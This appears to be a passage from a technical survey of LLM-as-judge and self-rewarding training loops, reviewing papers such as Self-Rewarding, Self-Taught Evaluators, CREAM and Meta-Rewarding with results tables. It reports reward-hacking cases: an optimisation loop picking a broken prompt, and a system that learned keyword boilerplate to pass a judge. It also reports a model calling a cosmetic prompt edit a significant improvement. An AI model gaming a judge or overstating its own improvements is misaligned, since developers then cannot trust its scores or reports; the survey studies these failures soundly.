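An extra level probably catches false alarms, which lowers *f*, more often than it catches missed errors, which would raise *h*. Suppose a critique says that step 4 of a proof divides by *x*, which could be zero. A reviewer of the critique only has to look at step 4, and can reject the objection if the proof has already ruled out zero. If the critique says that there are no errors, the reviewer has to search the whole proof, which is the original task.

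Each level also uses more computing time, so a fair test should give the comparison group the same number of model calls. For example, the model could write several independent critiques of the answer and take a majority vote. If the vote does just as well, the benefit came from the extra attempts rather than the extra level.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

A developer can improve a judge without changing its weights by rewriting its prompt. Unlike a correction to one answer, a better prompt also helps with later cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that revise the judge's prompt for contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

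The code-quality judge rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. After each run, the loop compared the judge's scores with reference labels, analysed the mismatches and changed the prompt. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories. The other 39 labels came from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so the results mostly measure agreement with another model.

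| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original prompt) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
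| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rounds two to five changed the judge's criteria, and none beat the original prompt on exact matches. This is discouraging because the loop had reference labels to learn from, which a model judging itself usually lacks. Round six kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that when a judge gives its score first, it then writes reasons to justify that score.

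The numbers are too small to settle this. The first five rounds differ by at most two repositories, and round six beat the original prompt by three. Each result comes from a single run, although Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case. Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying anyway.

The final prompt also did much better on the cases used to tune it. It matched the human scores for 80% of a 15-repository tuning set but only 51.9% of all 54 labels. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is a likely cause, but the change from human to model labels may explain some of the drop.

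In other cases, faults in the scoring led the loop to select bad prompts. An early version of the loop replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every missing score. Because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt as the best.

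Another loop was improving a system that flagged faulty contract clauses and explained its decisions. The judge of those explanations favoured certain keywords. The loop was not given these keywords, but because it kept whatever raised the score, it ended up instructing the system to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

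Wahi also added another level of review, a model that approved or rejected each proposed change to a prompt before the loop applied it. In about fifty iterations, the loop undid six approved changes after it reran the tests and performance fell. In one case, the pass rate dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer's input was only the text of each change, which was not enough to predict its effect.

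### When the model decides to stop

Instead of fixing the number of rounds, a developer might let the model decide when it has finished. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied this with six models that edited their own system prompts, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted changes, tested them in conversations, and either adopted a new version or declared that it had converged. Each model ran three times with no assigned goal, three times with the goal of becoming happier, and three times with the goal of becoming better, for 54 runs in total.

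The models declared convergence in 31 runs, and how often they did so depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared it in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o in only one of nine. The goal also mattered: across all models, 15 of 18 runs with no assigned goal ended in a declaration, compared with 7 of 18 with the goal of becoming better. Grok-4 declared convergence in none of its three runs with that goal but in all six of its other runs.

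Stroganov then checked whether the adopted changes had improved anything. For five of the models, he used the old and new prompts to generate new answers to the models' own test questions. The same model chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it, and the choice counted only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers. This check covered runs with the goal of becoming better.

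| Model | Runs that declared convergence | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Whether a model declares convergence or keeps going is weak evidence of whether it has reached a plateau. GPT-4o never declared convergence in these runs, even when Stroganov extended one of them to 101 versions, yet none of the 20 comparisons favoured either prompt. In one step of that run, it replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and described the result as a significant improvement. GPT-5.1 mostly kept going while its answers got worse.

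The two Claude models may have stopped at about the right time. Most of their wins came from the first prompt they wrote. Of the six comparisons involving later changes, two came out better, two came out worse, and two produced no consistent choice. But six comparisons can't rule out a better prompt.

Order bias could also explain the GPT-4o result. A judge that strongly prefers whichever answer comes first will reverse its choice when the answers swap places, even if one is better. Zheng and colleagues found this bias in GPT-4. Using a different judge, or questions with known answers, would help distinguish a real plateau from a judge's failure to detect which answer is better.

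None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 notes, reasons for changes and declarations of convergence that the models wrote, and found no case of a model repeating a test to see whether a difference persisted. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after testing 19 scenarios without finding a clear failure. Even if the 19 were a random sample of real use and the model would have noticed every failure, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

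## Training a judge on labels it makes itself

To train the judge's weights, a developer needs labels that mark which of two answers is better. A model can make these labels by scoring both answers, but then each label is only as good as the model's judgment. It can also write one answer to be worse on purpose, so that the developer knows the right verdict in advance. In either case, the developer should measure judging separately from answering, because one can improve without the other.

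### Scoring its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the best-known loop of the first kind from Llama 2 70B. They started with two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. The first set, 3,200 prompts with top-ranked responses, taught the model to answer. The second set taught it to judge, with 1,630 examples that each contained a response, a five-point rubric, a written justification and a score. People had ranked these responses but had not written justifications or scores, so a model trained only on the first set wrote them, and the researchers kept the examples whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

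Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model scored each answer three times with the rubric, and the loop averaged the scores.
4. The loop paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropped ties, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

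M2 was trained on 3,964 pairs built from M1's verdicts, and M3 on 6,942 pairs built from M2's. The model therefore learned from its own verdicts only twice, although Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include the supervised stage.

The researchers tested the judge on human-ranked responses that were not in its training data. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as people.

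| Model | What its training added | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Judge's pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | not given | 65.1% |
| M1 | Judging examples that agree with human rankings | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M2 | Pairs labelled by M1 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M3 | Pairs labelled by M2 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The judge improved by 16.6 points, and 13.6 of them came from the seed examples. The two self-labelled rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points. Both gains are close to the standard error, which is between 1 and 2 points on this 541-example test, depending on whether an example is a whole prompt or a single response. All five measures of agreement with people rose from M1 to M2, which makes the 1.7-point gain more credible. From M2 to M3, three rose, one stayed the same and one fell.

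The judge's improvement is surprising because the self-labelled pairs contained answers and no judgments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself an instruction-following task. The judging prompt contains instructions to apply five criteria, justify the score in up to 100 words and finish in a set format. A model that gets better at following instructions in general may also follow these more closely.

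Ties are another possible explanation. With a different rubric, the baseline judge's pairwise accuracy was only 26.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most likely, the judge gave many answers the same score and the measure counted those ties as errors. If so, a judge could gain accuracy by spreading out its scores, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. A developer can check this by separately measuring accuracy on the pairs that received different scores.

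The higher win rates don't show that the answers became more accurate either. Answers became 2.3 times as long on average between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The researchers describe performance on such benchmarks as roughly maintained and point out that the training prompts had little to do with these tests. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

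No step in this loop rewards the model for judging well. Silva and colleagues observe that most self-rewarding systems also focus on the answers. *Meta-Rewarding* and *RecurSE* later added a second level of evaluation to train the judge, but a developer can also train the judge directly with only one level.

### Writing a worse answer on purpose

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on pairs of answers whose correct label followed from how the pairs were made. For example, a model answers an instruction about how to get rust off a cast-iron pan. It then writes a similar instruction, such as how to stop a cast-iron pan from rusting, and answers that one well. The second answer is fluent and on a related topic, but it doesn't answer the original question, so the loop can label the first answer as better without using a judge.

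The judge then compares the two answers, shown in random order, and produces 15 judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. The loop discards every judgment that picks the wrong answer and keeps one of the others at random. If all 15 are wrong, it drops the pair. The loop then fine-tunes the original model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the remaining judgments to produce the next judge. Every round starts from this same model, so only the training data improves.

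This loop discards wrong verdicts, which can become wrong labels in self-rewarding, so the worst outcome is usually a lost example. However, the filter checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. Even a judge with just a 20% chance of picking the right answer on each attempt would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 96% of the time. The training data may therefore include poor reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict.

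The table gives accuracy on three sets of answer pairs. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the other two measure the judge's agreement with human verdicts.

| Round | RewardBench | Gain | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | +8.5 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | +2.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | +1.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | +0.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
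| 5 | 88.3 | +0.6 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

Two-thirds of the RewardBench gain came in the first round, when the judge trained on judgments written by Mixtral, a model from another developer. Mixtral also wrote all the answer pairs. The judge trained on its own judgments only in the next four rounds, which added 4.4 points.

The gains also depended on the kind of error the judge had to find. Accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning peaked at 83.9% in round three and ended at 81.0%, lower than after round one, even though all the training instructions came from a reasoning category. This may be because the worse answer in each training pair responds to the wrong question, so the judge gets much more practice noticing mismatches than finding faulty steps. That would also fit the nearly flat MT-Bench results, because ordinary answers seldom fail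 this way.

Altering the instruction worked better than asking a model for a bad answer. After one round, the judge trained with altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% for the judge trained with requested bad answers.

Wang and colleagues also ran the loop with human preference labels instead of constructed ones. RewardBench accuracy over four rounds was 85.6%, 86.3%, 87.0% and 87.0%. The first-round and reasoning scores were higher than with constructed labels, but the gains stopped at least as early. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that the labels are bad. The judge may already have learned most of what it can from a particular set of pairs.

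### Judging answers about images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A single model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, wrote the answers, introduced the errors and judged the pairs.

For open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, the model wrote a description and then an altered copy with mistakes added. In one example, a busy downtown of glass skyscrapers became a quiet suburb of colonial buildings. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, the loop marked it as better and a randomly chosen different answer as worse. Neither kind of label is certain, because the original description may contain mistakes of its own and the most common answer may be wrong.

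The loop kept a judgment only if the judge chose the right answer in both presentation orders. This filter is stricter than the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Only 19% of the data passed it at the start, rising to 43% by the fourth round.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.3% | 49.9% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
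| 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

Lin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. The average score rose by about 4.5 percentage points in the first round and by 1.8 per round after that, although it fell in round three. The researchers used the two test benchmarks to decide when to stop, which makes the final score somewhat optimistic. When scores vary from round to round, training is more likely to stop after a good round than a bad one.

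Results varied by task. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 51.4% at spotting invented details and from 29.7% to 50.3% on general instructions, but by less than 5 points on reasoning. On Multimodal RewardBench, safety accuracy rose from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this small gain to the lack of deliberately harmful content in the training pairs. As with the altered instructions, the judge mostly learned to find the kinds of flaws that the loop had added to its training data.

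For short-answer questions, the researchers also built pairs from the datasets' correct answers. Surprisingly, training on the majority answers produced a better judge, by about 9% on the two relevant categories. This was partly because more judgments passed the filter when the label was the majority answer, but some of the advantage remained when both sets were the same size. Lin and colleagues suspect that a judge can pick the correct answer for a poor reason, such as its style. But this could equally happen with majority answers, so the result still lacks a good explanation.

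In 2024, *Self-Taught Evaluators* reported 88.3% on RewardBench, ahead of a version of GPT-4 at 84.3% and about level with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.1%. Later text judges such as J1 (2025) are trained with reinforcement learning to reason about their verdicts, so these figures don't show how well a current judge can score. Among vision judges, GPT-4o scored 62.4% and 71.3% on the two benchmarks in the table, well above the self-trained 11B judge. The shrinking gains from round to round are probably more useful to a developer today than the scores.

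### Learning less when rankings are unstable

In some loops, performance declines instead of levelling off. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran self-rewarding on Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters and found that accuracy started to fall in the second self-labelled round. They attribute this to the model having to pick a better answer even when two are about equally good. Training then treats that nearly random choice as correct.

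Models of this size judged poorly when prompted with a rubric, so the researchers used a different score for each answer:

score = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the initial model)

An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. This is dangerous because the loop then rewards whatever it has already reinforced.

CREAM, short for consistency regularized self-rewarding language model, compares the current model's rankings with those of the previous round's model. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs. If the two models put eight of those pairs in the same order, the consistency rate for that prompt is 0.8. CREAM averages this rate over all prompts to get *C*. It then trains on each preference pair, giving weight *C* to the original labels and weight 1 − *C* to the swapped labels.

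The effect is easiest to see in the size of the training update. Let *P* be the probability that the model currently gives to the chosen answer being better. Then:

update ∝ *C* − *P*

Ordinary DPO has *C* = 1, so training keeps pushing *P* towards 100%. With *C* = 0.8, training stops pushing *P* up when it reaches 80%. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice benchmarks, all with known answers.

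| Self-labelled round | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

CREAM reached a higher peak than the plain loop and lost less than one point afterwards, while the plain loop ended almost 12 points below where it started. CREAM's judge was also more accurate, although neither judge ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly.

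It is less clear that CREAM works for the reason given. Because *C* is an average for the whole round, a pair with a stable ranking gets the same weight as a pair with an unstable one. The average rate in the first round was only 0.39. Under the formula, a rate below 0.5 trains the model to prefer the answer it ranked lower, yet accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues call this rate acceptable, but that does not explain the improvement. Gentler training may account for a little of it. Giving the ordinary DPO loss a quarter of its usual weight raised second-round accuracy from 80.71% to 81.32%, well below CREAM's accuracy.

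Consistency also can't reveal an error that both versions of the model have learned, and a high consistency rate will then make training give more weight to the resulting wrong labels.

### Keeping the two answers different

The second repair deals with pairs of answers that become too similar to teach the model much. DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart, and if the answers are nearly the same, the pushes nearly cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the training update shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

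They also measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, whose worst answers improved along with its best ones during training. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from each round, and the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds of plain self-rewarding.

The method uses answers from other versions of the model. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's own highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the 14, which often comes from the initial model, becomes the rejected answer. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The method then returns to the current model and trains it on the updated pairs.

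Each of these rounds takes two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. The table shows the best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Plain self-rewarding | Past and future answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.57% | 38.70% |
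| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The improvement was large for the 7B and 8B models, smaller for the 70B model and negligible for the 3B model. Without length adjustment, the 70B model gained less than one point. On tests with known answers, the 8B model did slightly better than with plain self-rewarding. On GSM8K, for example, it scored 56.3% compared with 55.0%.

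Most of the benefit came from the past model. After four rounds with rejected answers from the initial model and no future model, the 8B model had an unadjusted win rate of 29.06%, compared with 29.44% for the full method. A developer could reasonably leave out the future model, which is the more complicated part.

The plain loop was still improving in the fourth round, even though the difference between answers was shrinking. The 8B model's unadjusted win rate rose by 2.6 points, more than in the third round. Similar pairs probably slow learning, but this experiment doesn't establish that they cause the plateau. The method also can't make up for a poor judge, because the current model still does all the scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't amplify gains if plain self-rewarding produces none.

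### How much of the signal comes from outside

All five loops contain some outside signal, though little of it enters after the first round.

| Loop | Seed labels | Help from other models | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 answers and 1,630 judging examples | Llama 2-Chat writes prompts; Claude 2 helps decide when to stop training in each round | The model's own scores |
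| Self-Taught Evaluators | None | Mixtral writes the answer pairs and the first judgments | The altered instruction |
| Vision-language judge | None | None | Planted errors and majority answers |
| CREAM | About 3,400 answers | None | The model's own rankings |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 5,000 answers and 1,871 judging examples | GPT-4o evaluates the answers in the judging examples | The model's own scores |

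"None" is an overstatement, because both judges trained on constructed pairs began as instruction-tuned models. *Self-Taught Evaluators* acknowledges as a limitation that the method needs a starting model that already makes reasonable judgments.

Two of the papers replaced the self-judge with an outside one, which measures more directly how much an outside signal helps. In the *Temporal Self-Rewarding* experiments, scores from an outside judge with 6 billion parameters trained the 8B model about as well as the model's own scores did. Scores from a 13-billion-parameter judge worked clearly better, in both the plain loop and the repaired one.

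In the *CREAM* experiments, an outside judge helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. This judge was a specialised reward model that also had access to the correct answers. Llama 3 started at 80.2% and reached 83.4% after two rounds of CREAM, slightly above the 82.1% it reached with the outside judge. Llama 2 started at 49.4% and reached only 50.5% with CREAM, compared with 59.4% with the outside judge. CREAM prevented the decline that Llama 2 showed in the plain loop, but almost all the improvement available to the model required information it didn't have.

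## Adding a judge of judgments

In Self-Rewarding, the model labels only pairs of answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Tianhao Wu and colleagues, has the model label pairs of judgments too. The researchers argued that self-rewarding levels off early because nothing trains the judge, and that training it should keep the answers improving for longer.

### The procedure

The loop starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers first fine-tuned on the judging examples from Self-Rewarding. A full round has six steps:

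1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer 11 times, each time giving reasons and a score out of 5, and the loop averages the scores.
3. For each prompt, the loop pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
4. The loop also picks the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The model, now acting as meta-judge, compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
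5. The loop converts the results into a rating for each judgment and pairs the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one.
6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair, and the new model starts the next round.

Only the first two of the four rounds included steps 4 and 5. The other two trained the model on answers alone.

Evaluation takes far more model calls than answering. Each round produces 35,000 answers and 385,000 judgments. Comparing every pair of 11 judgments in both orders takes another 110 comparisons per prompt, or up to 550,000 per round. The researchers chose 11 judgments because, in early tests, using more did not bring the scores closer to human rankings.

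Step 5 corrects for a meta-judge that favours one position. If the judgment shown first wins a share *q* of all comparisons, a win from first place counts as 1 − *q* and a win from second place as *q*. The loop then fits Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, by finding the ratings that make the weighted results most probable under this formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of A − rating of B))

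### An example with three judgments

Judgments A and B both gave the rusty-pan answer a 4, but only A had a good reason, which was that the answer included an irrelevant history of cast iron. A third judgment, C, gave it a 5 and found no fault. Suppose the judgment shown first wins 60% of the round's comparisons, so a win counts 0.4 for a judgment shown first and 0.6 for one shown second.

| Pair | Result in the two orders | Weighted wins |
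|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins both times | A 1.0, B 0 |
| A and C | Whichever comes first wins | A 0.4, C 0.4 |
| B and C | Whichever comes first wins | B 0.4, C 0.4 |

The best-fitting ratings are about +0.84 for A, 0 for C and −0.84 for B. The loop marks A as chosen and B as rejected. Both gave a score of 4, so this pair can teach the model which reason to give but not which score.

The meta-judge also tended to choose longer judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second.

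### Keeping the answers short

Answers more than doubled in length under the original Self-Rewarding loop. *Meta-Rewarding* limits this growth in step 3 by treating answers with similar scores as equally good. A setting ρ, between 0 and 1, fixes how wide the top and bottom groups are:

top group: from (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score, up to the highest score

bottom group: from the lowest score, up to (1 − ρ) × lowest score + ρ × highest score

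The loop chooses the shortest answer in the top group and rejects the longest in the bottom group. If the average scores for a prompt run from 3.0 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4, the top group covers 3.9 to 4.5 and the bottom group 3.0 to 3.6. The loop would then choose a shorter answer that scored 4.0 over a longer one that scored 4.5. With ρ at 0, only the scores matter.

This worked well. Answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth.

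### Whether the answers improved

The comparison model used the same loop without judgment pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with gains in percentage points.

| Round | With meta-judge | Gain | Without meta-judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | | 25.47% | |
| 1 | 27.85% | +2.38 | 26.93% | +1.46 |
| 2 | 32.66% | +4.81 | 30.38% | +3.45 |
| 3 | 35.45% | +2.79 | 34.87% | +4.49 |
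| 4 | 39.44% | +3.99 | 35.49% | +0.62 |

With a meta-judge, the second round produced the largest gain and the fourth the next largest, so there is no plateau through round four. One could still appear in round five. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the order of the gains could be due to chance.

The final lead of almost four points is harder to credit to the meta-judge. After three rounds the lead was only 0.58 points, even though judges trained on judgment pairs had labelled the answers for two of those rounds. Nearly all of the lead appeared in the fourth round, when neither model was training on judgments. A better judge's benefits might take time to build up, but chance variation in either model's fourth round could also explain the jump, and the paper reports only one run of each loop.

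Results on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, are closer. After three rounds, the model without a meta-judge scored 28.2% and the model with one scored 27.6%. After four rounds, the scores were 27.3% and 29.1%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly two points either way. The meta-judge model gained 8.5 points over the original Llama, but 3.6 of those came from the initial fine-tuning on judging examples, before any self-judging.

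Besides the judgment pairs, the two loops differed in length control. The researchers set ρ to 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4 in the four rounds with a meta-judge, but to 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 without one. When they tried stronger length control in the comparison model's fourth round, its adjusted win rate rose only to 35.83%, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole lead. A more informative control would have been a model trained on judgment pairs with randomly picked winners. Without it, we can't tell how much of the lead came from the meta-judge's choices and how much from extra practice at writing judgments.

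GPT-4 models graded all the tests of answer quality, and none of these tests measured accuracy against known answers. The model improved in 17 of 18 AlpacaEval categories, but mathematics was among the categories that barely changed.

### Whether the judging improved

The researchers tested the judges in three ways. First, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check whether it agreed. Second, every judge ranked the same 170 pairs, which GPT-4 had already judged consistently. Third, the judges ranked answers that people had already ranked. The table shows agreement with ties removed. Each cell lists the meta-judge model first and the comparison model second.

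| Round | Pairs the judge chose | Pairs GPT-4 chose | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.51% | 51.79% | 64.59% |
| 1 | 68.75% / 59.59% | 57.23% / 57.97% | 61.98% / 65.04% |
| 2 | 72.34% / 60.00% | 56.58% / 53.43% | 68.33% / 67.17% |
| 3 | 76.80% / 72.68% | 61.24% / 55.90% | 65.24% / 61.63% |
| 4 | 79.33% / 78.42% | 59.54% / 53.12% | 64.82% / 62.22% |

When each judge chose its own test pairs, the meta-judge model led the comparison model by 12 points after two rounds but by less than one after four, even though the comparison model hadn't trained on any judgment pairs. This test is a little unfair, because each judge is scored on a different set of pairs and can do well by picking two answers of obviously different quality.

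The pairs that GPT-4 chose make a fairer test, and on them the final lead was 6.4 points, or about 11 of the 170 pairs. Each of the two scores compared has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Before any of this training, Llama scored 56.49%, only 3 points below the final judge.

Agreement with people peaked after round two, when judge training ended, and then fell back almost to where it started. The comparison model peaked in the same round, only about one point lower, so the peak can't safely be credited to the meta-judge. In its preprint version, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* acknowledges that the improvement did not last and suggests that the model's answers had drifted away from the kind of text people write. It also says that the judge improved little on answers it had not written itself. The version published at the EMNLP conference in 2025 has the same numbers but leaves out both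 remarks.

These tests suggest that judge training helped somewhat, with a small lead on all three measures after the fourth round, but they don't support the claim that the judge kept getting better. In their survey, Silva and colleagues say that the method's gains plateau over the rounds. That fits the human rankings but not the win rates, where the fourth round brought one of the larger gains.

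### How the meta-judge stopped being useful

Judge training probably ended after two rounds because, according to the paper's limitations section, the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third. That bias had grown quickly, along with a preference for high scores.

| What the meta-judge preferred | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
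| The judgment shown first, when scores were equal | 47.79% | 87.75% |

Comparing judgments in both orders does not solve the second problem. If every comparison has a winner and the judgment shown first wins 87.75% of the time, the same judgment can win in both orders for at most 24.5% of pairs. In the rest, the two orders contradict each other, and the weighting gives both judgments equal credit. By round two, the meta-judge's verdict depended almost entirely on the score when the scores differed and mostly on the order when they didn't, so the quality of the reasons could have little effect.

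In the pan example, judgment C now beats A and B because it gave a 5. A and B each win when shown first when the two are compared, so they tie for last place. The loop breaks ties at random, so half the time it will train the model to prefer C, which missed the fault, over A, which found it. Step 4 makes this unnecessarily worse by picking the answer whose scores varied most, because that is where a preference for high scores has the most effect on which judgment wins.

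Training on such pairs makes the judge give higher scores. Its average score on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. Since the scale ends at 5, good answers have less room to rise than weaker ones, so their average scores move closer together.

A simple model shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose a judge gives only 4s and 5s, and its judgments are independent. It gives a good answer a 5 in 60% of its judgments and a weaker answer a 5 in 20%. With 11 judgments of each, the good answer gets the higher average about 97% of the time. If the judge becomes more generous and the shares rise to 85% and 75%, the good answer gets the higher average only about 63% of the time. The two tie in 18% of cases, and the weaker answer scores higher in the other 19%. DPO treats all the resulting labels as equally certain.

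When all seven answers to a prompt get the same score, the top and bottom groups both contain all seven. The length control then chooses the shortest answer and rejects the longest. Unless the loop drops such prompts, they train the model only to write shorter answers.

The judge recovered some detail by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allowed only whole numbers. The researchers point out that these fractional scores help to separate good answers, but they also report that scores approaching the maximum made further improvement hard to detect. They suggest that a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between answers could help.

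Loops that use reinforcement learning have the same problem with tied scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures it with a tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group that receive identical rewards. In its example, six of eight answers receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Under GRPO, the model learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the six top-scoring answers is best. A developer can compute the tie rate without any correct labels, and a rising rate is an early warning that the judge is becoming less able to tell answers apart.

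Nobody trained or checked the meta-judge in this loop. It shared its weights with the judge, and its preferences shifted as a side effect of training on other tasks. A third level that judged the meta-judge's comparisons might have caught the shift, but it would have used the same weights, and the researchers didn't test one. They also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether a larger model would develop these biases more slowly.

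### Filtering judgments without training

A meta-judge can also filter out bad judgments without changing the model's weights. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct labels for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. This test directly measures whether a meta-judge can recognise a correct judgment, which the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments did not do. The meta-judge scored each judgment from 1 to 5, and the filter kept those above 4.5.

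| Judge | Meta-judge | Kept judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 61.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 68.89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by vote | 77.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 50.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 51.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 67.77% |

Llama's judgments were no better than chance, and having it check them barely helped. The percentages for the four subject areas imply that it approved 340 of its 350 judgments. All ten it rejected were wrong, but it also approved 164 wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini's precision rose 7 points when it checked its own judgments, although its precision on mathematics fell from 78.57% to 71.43%.

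The vote's advantage may come partly from stricter filtering, since a judgment needed approval from more than half of the meta-judges, which meant both when there were two. Precision was lower, at 72.58%, when the two models discussed the judgments before scoring them, and it fell to 65.38% when another model summarised the discussion. Li and colleagues suggest that discussion makes the models' opinions converge, which removes the benefit of having two. They tried many arrangements on the same 350 pairs, so the best arrangement would probably do less well on new pairs.

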